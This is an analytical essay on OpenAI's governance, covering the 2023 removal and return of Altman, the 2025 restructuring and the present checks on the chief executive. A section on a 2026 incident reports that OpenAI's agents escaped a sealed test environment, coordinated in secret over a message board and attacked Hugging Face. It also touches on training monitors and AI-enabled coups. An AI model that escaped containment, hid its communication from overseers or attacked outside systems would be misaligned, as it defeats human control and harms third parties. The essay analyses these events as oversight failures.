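Sutskever told Altman of his removal on a video call the next day, and Altman quickly lost access to his email and company devices (BNN Bloomberg (2023)). In the public announcement, the board said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI (2023)). It gave no examples. The board announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman quit that afternoon, according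 to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

When employees suggested to Sutskever that Altman's removal was a "hostile takeover", he rejected the phrase and said the removal was necessary to protect OpenAI's mission, according to the journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in Tsai (2023). McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way", and he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend.

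#### The offer to Anthropic

On the Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders Dario and Daniela Amodei had both worked at OpenAI. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said in his deposition that he didn't know which side had approached the other. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

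OpenAI's lawyer asked at length about the proposal and about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. The lawyer seemed to suggest that the outsiders favoured a competitor. Sutskever had heard only speculation that Anthropic had contacted a director that month. The proposal could also fit the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival. But it would have put two of the leading AI laboratories under one leadership, which would be odd for directors to support if they were worried about concentrated control.

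#### The staff revolt

Meanwhile the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. She had a point, because the nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit humanity, not to preserve the company, but her reply badly failed to win over people whose jobs and savings were at stake. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but he didn't think this was such a case.

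The directors had also counted on Murati. She had complained to Altman in writing in September 2022 about "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and had supplied Sutskever's evidence. But once she was interim chief executive, she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board to justify its decision more fully. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati did not understand that her own support would have helped to do that.

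Murati even rehired Altman, according to text messages that Field describes. On Sunday, 19 November, the board told staff that it stood by its decision, and Murati wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was "not putting [her] name on this". That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Altman, waiting for news, asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Directionally very bad."

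Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department (Good Morning America). It also offered to hire every other OpenAI employee. Meyer (2023) wrote that Monday in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that the two men "now work for Microsoft", but Altman treated the offer as a fallback. He thanked Microsoft's leaders, in a message to staff after his return, for being ready to welcome everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal" (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

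More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. That was probably nearly the whole staff, which press reports had underestimated at about 700. The employees wrote that the way the board had removed the two men had "undermined our mission and company". They also objected to the board replacing Murati, who was the first to sign.

Sutskever also signed, threatening to quit unless the board, of which he was a member, resigned. He wrote on the Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported the reversal that morning. He gave the same explanation for it each time he testified. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the jury, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion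 OpenAI fortune during trial*. He had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time and denied having worried about losing them. His explanation suggests that he had misjudged what would happen if Altman left, but did not necessarily change his mind about Altman.

On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, for the time being, to the board.

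#### Microsoft's part

Nadella told the jury that he had not demanded Altman's return, and that Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and had prepared to hire OpenAI's people if necessary (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He hardly needed to make a formal demand, because his offer gave the staff somewhere to go. Their threat to leave would have been much weaker without it.

The rescue would have meant paying employees for their OpenAI shares, which Lightcap estimated in a text to Altman and Nadella would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. That was roughly double what Microsoft had already invested in the company.

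Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott also discussed possible directors to oversee Altman, in a text thread that included Altman himself. Scott gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, a "strong, strong no", GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports. Days earlier, Smith had publicly praised OpenAI's nonprofit control as a safeguard. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the new board.

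### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Wang reported that he said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not known about some of the specific accusations. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal". According to Quartz, he complained that the directors had given him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming.

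There is a good case that the board's process was flawed. Sutskever himself called it "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The board said in its announcement that it had carried out a "deliberative review process", but it had not asked Altman to answer the charges, and Sutskever knew of no discussion about interviewing the witnesses he had named.

On the new board, Taylor and Summers formed a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings but not the report.

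WilmerHale found that the directors removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that the November announcement accurately described their decision and reasons. They believed that removing him would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. They acted quickly and did not warn important people outside the board, hold a full inquiry or let Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

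WilmerHale's wording means that the directors did not have to dismiss Altman, but leaves open whether they had good reason to. Good Morning America reported this more strongly, as a finding that the removal "wasn't warranted". The summary also does not say whether Altman lied. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

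WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This seems to contradict McCauley, since three of the six incidents she confirmed involved safety reviews. Both accounts could be true if the directors were less concerned about whether those models were dangerous than about whether Altman was telling them the truth. The law professor David Schizer said a board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, would prove the facts.

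One weakness of the review was that its two overseers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board and, as she recalled, Taylor himself had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either overseer's independence. Without the full report, outsiders can't check whether WilmerHale considered each incident the directors later described under oath.

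### Was this the 2017 principle in action?

The directors did not accuse Altman of trying to become a dictator. He had one of the board's six votes and no controlling shares, and the directors needed no one's permission to dismiss him. Murati said her own concerns were "completely management related". In an email to Microsoft colleagues that weekend, published by Internal Tech Emails, Scott began his account of the events by saying that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss".

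Honesty and control are hard to separate, because a chief executive who controls what the directors know can escape their oversight without changing any rules. Directors can't overrule a decision they haven't heard about, and they won't demand a safety review that they wrongly believe has taken place. If Altman launched ChatGPT without telling the board, the board had no chance to check that decision, whatever its legal powers.

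The disputes over board seats come closest to what Sutskever and Brockman had feared in 2017. Musk's terms would have let him stay in charge by refusing new directors. According to Toner, Altman helped block the safety experts the outsiders wanted and tried to push out the director who was questioning him most. Toner also came close to losing her own seat. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he told Altman or others that he supported removing her.

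If Toner had left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats. D'Angelo and McCauley could still have dismissed Altman, but only if Sutskever voted with them. If D'Angelo had left too, Sutskever and McCauley could not have outvoted Altman and Brockman. Altman would not have had absolute control by himself, since he would still have needed an ally, but the board would have been much less able to refuse him.

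One piece of evidence mentions AGI directly. While the outcome was still in doubt, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was summarising the directors' views during a crisis, so the words may not be theirs. Even if they are, they express an objection to Altman in particular, whereas the 2017 principle applies to everybody. The directors spent the weekend looking for someone to replace him.

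The principle that no one person should control AGI depends on the people who can overrule a leader knowing what he is doing. The board's removal of Altman is best understood as an attempt to enforce that condition. OpenAI already had a structure in which the board could overrule the chief executive, and the directors believed Altman was undermining it. Replacing him was one way to make that structure work again, and not necessarily a failure to follow the principle.

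Sutskever and Brockman ended up on opposite sides. In 2017 they had jointly told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted. By 2023 Sutskever had written 52 pages about his doubts, while Brockman was so close to Altman that he resigned within hours of the dismissal. When Altman and Brockman returned, Altman wrote that "Greg and I are partners in running this company". Two people could agree that nobody should control AGI alone and still disagree about whether Altman was a danger, and the principle gave them no way to settle that disagreement.

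Sutskever has since become more pessimistic about who will end up in charge of AGI. In his deposition he said that whoever controls it will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing among the candidates will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for "a saint" to gain that control. In 2017 this would have been an argument for limiting every leader's power, but in the deposition he seemed to assume that one person would be in charge.

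### Was the ability to leave the greatest power after all?

In 2017, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave, and they replied that a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual. Six years later, the staff's threat to leave forced the board to back down within days. Brockman quit the afternoon Altman was removed, and the following Monday Sutskever threatened to do the same.

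Musk was right that people who can leave have power over a company like OpenAI. He had offered this as a safeguard against himself, but in 2023 employees' threat to leave protected the chief executive from the board. In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman considered only whether this power would be enough to restrain a dictator and overlooked that employees could also use it to protect one.

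Their reply to Musk was about individuals, and they have done better on that point. Sutskever and several others involved in the events of 2023 left OpenAI in 2024, and the company kept growing. By May 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion. One researcher's resignation does little damage when hundreds of others can continue the work. The revolt worked because almost everybody threatened to leave at once and Microsoft could offer them the money and computers to continue elsewhere. Without that offer, they might have scattered among competitors. Murati urged Nadella to show his support publicly because it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", the two men whose control of AGI the founders had worried about in 2017.

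Sutskever and Brockman's prediction was also about a company much closer to AGI than OpenAI was in 2023. If AI systems could do most of the researchers' work, threatening to quit would give the researchers much less leverage. We therefore can't tell from the revolt whether the prediction was right.

### Had Altman become impossible to remove?

In June 2023, Altman told an interviewer that it was important that the board could fire him. When the directors did so five months later, they had the legal power, enough votes and, if their sworn accounts are accurate, substantial reasons. But he returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats over it. This suggests that he had become impossible to remove in practice. Future directors would know what had happened to their predecessors and might hesitate to challenge him.

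A more charitable interpretation is that a poorly prepared board tried to make a huge decision and everyone else stopped it. The directors gave the staff no evidence, did not warn Microsoft and chose a successor who was unwilling to defend them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, says they failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. In August 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had wanted a way to overrule Musk if "literally everyone else disagreed". In November 2023 the staff overruled four directors whose decision almost everyone else opposed.

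The letter also makes staff support for Altman himself look stronger than it was. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared that otherwise her colleagues would all end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop the company from disintegrating. Others may have signed for similar reasons, or because nearly everyone around them had. They were choosing between Altman and the collapse of their employer, so signing didn't mean they preferred him to a competent replacement.

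The board's mistakes are probably enough to explain why this attempt failed. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". The directors might have kept enough staff to survive if they had warned Microsoft in advance, had Murati's public support, and shown employees what they knew about the safety reviews. They did none of this, so the episode doesn't show that a better-prepared board would also have lost.

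Even a better-prepared board would have faced people with a lot to lose. Lightcap estimated that the employees' shares were worth about $25 billion, and Microsoft had its own investment to protect. The employees and Microsoft could overrule the directors, though they didn't share the directors' duty to put humanity's interests first. Both had formally accepted that the mission came before their returns, but in November 2023 the directors asked them to risk those returns without telling them why.

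## Who can overrule OpenAI's chief executive now?

Formally, more people can overrule Altman now than in November 2023. He shares the company's board with eight outsiders, a committee of the nonprofit can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and two state attorneys general can take the nonprofit to court. The committee has delayed releases, and the attorneys general pressed OpenAI to drop a plan to end the nonprofit's control. No director is known to have tried to dismiss Altman again.

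### The new board

The settlement of November 2023 left D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers in charge, and they chose the rest of the board. In March 2024, after WilmerHale had finished its review, they gave Altman back his seat and added three outsiders: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Over the next ten months the board added the retired general and former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. Summers and Simo have since left.

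Brockman and Sutskever never got their board seats back, so Altman became the only director who works for OpenAI. The outside directors therefore no longer need the vote of one of his subordinates to dismiss him.

Critics dispute whether they are independent in a fuller sense. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, found commercial ties for six of the ten people on the nonprofit's board in September 2026. Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. The other two, David Vélez and Robin Vince, head the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, which both buy from OpenAI. They joined the board in July 2026, according to *OpenAI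 adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

These ties matter more for decisions about safety than for decisions about Altman's job. A customer gains from a quick release and bears very little of the risk to everyone else. But it doesn't need Altman in particular to run its supplier, so the ties don't make the five outsiders his allies.

### The people who left

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Jan Leike had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike resigned the same week as Sutskever and wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Murati left that September, along with the chief research officer, Bob McGrew. In October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which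 had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

None of these teams could overrule Altman. But the current directors still depend on what people inside the company choose to tell them, and Sutskever and Murati, who supplied most of the evidence against Altman in 2023, have both left.

The turnover also has ordinary explanations. Sutskever and Murati founded their own AI companies, as senior researchers at successful laboratories often do, and other teams took over some of the work. But the turnover has continued. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, days before the company's worst known security incident.

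### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than it had expected, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. Under this plan, nobody with a legal duty to put humanity first could have dismissed the chief executive or stopped a model.

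Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October because OpenAI is registered in her state, and California's, Rob Bonta, also reviewed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

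OpenAI was also under public pressure. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta in April to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to him ten days after the reversal, said the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The newspaper added that companies commonly use such rights to entrench their founders. A nonprofit that appoints all the directors can shield the company's managers from everyone else, as well as protect the public from those managers.

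### How the 2025 structure works

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth $130 billion. KPBS (2025) reported that Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's analysis of the company's filings, compares the new structure with the previous one and with the abandoned plan.

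| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the company | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | The company's own board |
| The nonprofit's power over directors | It ran the company directly | That of a minority shareholder | It alone appoints them, and it can remove them |
| The nonprofit's power over safety | Full | None | It can require safeguards or halt a release |
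| The nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |
| The nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

The Foundation appoints directors through a special class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. This right does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake in the company, which may have fallen to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and could fall further.

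In 2017, Musk wanted a right to name directors that would have worked much like the Foundation's. But several people have to agree before the Foundation can use its right, and no one can inherit that right because the Foundation is a charity.

The other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, they would need about 90% of the remaining shares. If the Foundation held 22%, they would need about 86%. Investors can therefore remove a director they think is too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

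The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's is a weakness that no voting rule fixes. In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so when the Foundation supervises the company, its directors are largely supervising themselves. They have different legal duties in each role, and the attorneys general require them to take annual training on the difference. Reporters from CalMatters, a California news organisation, asked OpenAI what would keep the Foundation independent but got no reply, according to KPBS.

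The attorneys general required that, by late October 2026, a second director sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI probably met that condition in September, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports his seat at the Foundation and mentions none at the company. Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models with human feedback while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He was one of the four safety researchers the old board considered in 2023 before it deadlocked over new members.

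### Dismissing Altman

The company's board had nine members after Vélez and Vince joined. According to David Schizer, a simple majority could dismiss the chief executive only until 2025, so the threshold is now presumably higher than five votes. A two-thirds rule would require six. The eight outsiders on the board could reach either number by themselves.

The Foundation's board can also replace the chief executive indirectly, by removing the company's directors and appointing others who are willing to do it. If nobody has left, the board has eleven members, including Christiano, and an ordinary majority is six. Kolter and Christiano would need only four of the other outsiders to join them, but those four would be outvoted on the company's own board. This is the main practical benefit of having directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, and each additional one would reduce the number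 of company directors needed.

Directors have these votes but may be unwilling to use them after what happened to their predecessors. By March 2026 OpenAI's valuation was more than ten times what it had been in November 2023, so a badly handled dismissal could now cost employees and shareholders far more.

Overruling Altman would be easier in some ways than it was in 2023. The present directors have seen what happens when a board acts without warning its investors or giving its reasons. Microsoft also has a little less hold over the company. It gave up its observer's seat on the board in 2024 and its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing in 2025, although OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $250 billion of its services (Fortune, 2025). D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman, is still on both boards.

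But a board usually needs a reason to act, and directors who meet a few times a year will rarely find one by themselves. In 2023, they needed Sutskever's memo. So although the directors can legally dismiss the chief executive, they would probably do it only after a scandal or a disaster, or if a senior insider came to them again.

### Stopping a model

Altman's management normally decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

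Altman sat on this committee when the board created it in May 2024. He left that September, and Kolter took over as chair. The restructuring then made the committee's power clearer. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and according to the Delaware Department of Justice it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings and must receive the same information as its members. When directors of the Foundation or the company decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

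The committee's power to refuse a single decision is the strongest formal check on Altman at OpenAI today, because the committee can use it without removing him. In 2023, the directors had to either tolerate his decisions or dismiss him.

The committee has delayed releases, according to Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's questions had held up a release on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. He was testifying in a trial where OpenAI's safeguards were under attack, but he was under oath and the claim is specific. It is harder to know how much the delays hurt the company, because neither he nor OpenAI has said publicly which models were involved or how long they were delayed. Even if the committee can hold up a minor product for a week, it might find it hard to refuse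 one that investors were waiting for.

#### The Hugging Face incident

The committee can stop only what it knows about, and events in summer 2026 suggest that this may be a serious limit. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

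Not For Private Gain reconstructed the decisions that led up to the attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's reports and the press. The agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

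Employees made all of these choices. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee before the attack. This looks more like a failure of the organisation than a case of one man overruling everyone else. People far below the chief executive seem to have been able to let a dangerous test go on, and the part-time directors with the authority to stop it may not have known they needed to.

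The Foundation has few people who could find out for them. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive by September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff oversees the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is accurate for safety research, which he had been asked about, but it leaves out that the nonprofit is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

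Christiano's arrival gives the committee someone who could question OpenAI's researchers as an equal. When he joined, he wrote that there was a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, Сизов reported.

#### Stopping a training run

A model can be dangerous before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so it also matters who can stop training. The committee's authority to do this is less clear. The Delaware terms let it oversee "model development and deployment" and require safeguards, but they expressly allow it to halt only releases. OpenAI has not published its September 2024 resolution on the committee's powers or the contract it later signed giving the committee a right of approval.

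OpenAI itself initiated the known pauses. On 18 August 2026, it stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework, for hacking. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later and released Astra in early September.

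The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, and OpenAI followed this rule when it paused. But it had promised to update the framework before any model became so capable, and had not done so, so it had to decide what the safeguards should be during the pause. The company seems to have recognised the problem. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It called a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, an "aspirational north star".

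OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a run quickly. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, according to its *Safety* page. Nine days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order.

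An automatic stop is valuable because it works without an executive first deciding that stopping is worthwhile. Someone still has to decide when to restart, which took OpenAI three days in July. The published rules leave that decision mainly to Altman's managers, who can halt or resume a training run. The committee's clearest power begins when those managers want to release the resulting model.

### Changing the rules

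Before 2025 the directors of the nonprofit could rewrite its bylaws without asking anyone. Now the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge important assets, or create new shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its Class N shares. The attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to study the proposal.

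Notice doesn't give an attorney general a veto, so one who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. But 21 days is long enough to ask for an injunction, and the attorneys general have already gotten a plan changed without suing.

These rules will matter most when OpenAI sells shares to the public. It confidentially filed draft paperwork with the American securities regulator on 8 June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on a draft before investors see it. OpenAI does not appear to have published its draft by early December, so the public can't yet see what classes of shares it will have or how many votes each will carry.

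Founders of technology companies often keep control after a listing by holding shares with extra votes. Altman is not known to have any. The Foundation would have to approve giving him shares that carry votes for directors. Altman has a vote on the Foundation's board, and most of the other directors there are the same people who would have proposed the change. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

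On the day OpenAI filed for its IPO, Altman published a post arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Like the Charter, this principle concerns OpenAI's power over the rest of the world and sets no limit on its chief executive.

### Enforcing the mission from outside

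The public can't vote for OpenAI's directors, and Musk's attempt to enforce its charitable purpose as a donor failed because he sued too late. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiary is "all of humanity".

She and Bonta obtained 20 commitments. Besides the rules on directors and safety, OpenAI must use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission and report on its progress every year. Its senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their authority over the company under the abandoned plan. In theory, they had more authority under the old structure than they do now, because the nonprofit ran everything, but they had no regular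 meetings or specific promises to enforce.

They can use a second law in California, which penalises a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published safety framework. That is a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI wrote a separate document in May 2026 to comply with this law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, because it mostly covers models released to the public and makes outside testing optional. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the two documents as complementary, and says that the older one will continue to guide the company where its practices go beyond the law. Both descriptions can be right, because OpenAI may well keep the older document's stricter promises even though a regulator can't fine it under this law for breaking them.

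The commitments may not protect the 2017 principle that no one person should control AGI. Directors must put the mission above profit only in matters of "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. They plainly cover a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it is much less clear whether they cover a contract that would give a government, or OpenAI's own leaders, too much power. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the safety committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The Charter warns against uses that "unduly concentrate power", but if such a use is not a safety matter, the directors may weigh it against revenue like any other business decision.

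### Has Altman's position become stronger?

Critics have a good case that the nonprofit's control has weakened. It used to manage the company and could have kept AGI off the market. It has given up both powers, and it no longer receives the profits above a cap. It also has a right to extra shares if their value rises tenfold within fifteen years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in October 2025, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter later testified about two delayed models, but that is a modest record for an organisation that is supposed to be in charge.

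OpenAI can reply that the old powers were mostly theoretical. The nonprofit controlled everything in November 2023, and its directors still could not enforce their most important decision. Since then the board has gained a large majority of outsiders and a committee that can refuse a release without causing a crisis, and attorneys general are watching the company. By December 2026 the Foundation had also become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It could easily afford its own staff to inspect the company but has chosen not to hire one.

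Altman has much less formal power than Musk would have had under the terms of September 2017. Other directors can outvote him on both boards, he has no seat on the safety committee, and he can't appoint directors by himself. But power has become concentrated in eleven people who answer mostly to one another, nine of whom help run the business they are supposed to restrain.

Altman is protected mainly because the people who could overrule him have little reason to do so while the company is doing well, and depend on his managers to tell them when it isn't. The safety committee is the most likely to overrule him, since it has done something similar before and survived. Dismissal is much less likely, and the directors would have to be willing to risk several hundred billion dollars of other people's money on their own judgement.

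## Is the principle right, and what would secure it?

Eleven people share top authority at OpenAI, so the company satisfies the 2017 principle that no one person should have absolute control of AGI. Whether that is reassuring depends on what is wrong with one-person control. If the only problem were that Musk or Altman might be the wrong person, choosing a better leader would solve it.

### Why a good leader isn't enough

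Sutskever and Brockman had worried that Musk would change his mind about giving up control. A leader could do this in good faith. After promising to step back in three years, they might find that a rival was close behind, or that the next model was unusually dangerous, and conclude that it was the wrong moment. There will probably be a reason like that whatever the date, and a leader with absolute control also decides whether the reason is good enough.

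Some people give up power, as George Washington did in 1783 when he resigned as commander of the American army, though he might have been able to rule. But nobody can be sure beforehand who will, and the people who reach such positions aren't a random sample. In his 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever compared the people likely to end up in charge of AGI to politicians. "That's how the world seems to work," he said, though he thought it was "worth trying" to get a saint into the job.

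That comparison is a good argument for the principle. Countries that have to choose between ambitious politicians limit the winner's power and hold another election a few years later, so they don't have to find one they can trust completely. The public doesn't choose who runs an AI laboratory, so it has even more reason to want limits on that person.

A leader whose intentions never changed could still make mistakes, and one with absolute control could continue with them after everyone else had noticed. Customers and investors normally correct a company's mistakes by taking their money elsewhere. A company far ahead in AGI might not need their money, so this correction would weaken as the consequences of its mistakes grew.

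Groups make mistakes too. Four directors voted to remove Altman in 2023, apparently without checking Sutskever's memo with the people it named. Adding people to a decision helps prevent errors only if they have their own sources of information and are willing to disagree.

The argument from succession is simpler. Even an ideal leader will die or retire, and the next one may be much worse. The founders could have addressed this risk by fixing the succession in advance, but a rule that Musk couldn't change would itself have limited his control.

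### How AI could make one person's rule permanent

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, a hardline coup in the Soviet Union failed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, even in an established democracy. They described three ways this might happen.

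A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader personally. The leader could do this openly and justify it as a way to save money or lives. Nobody would then be left in the chain of command to refuse an unlawful order.

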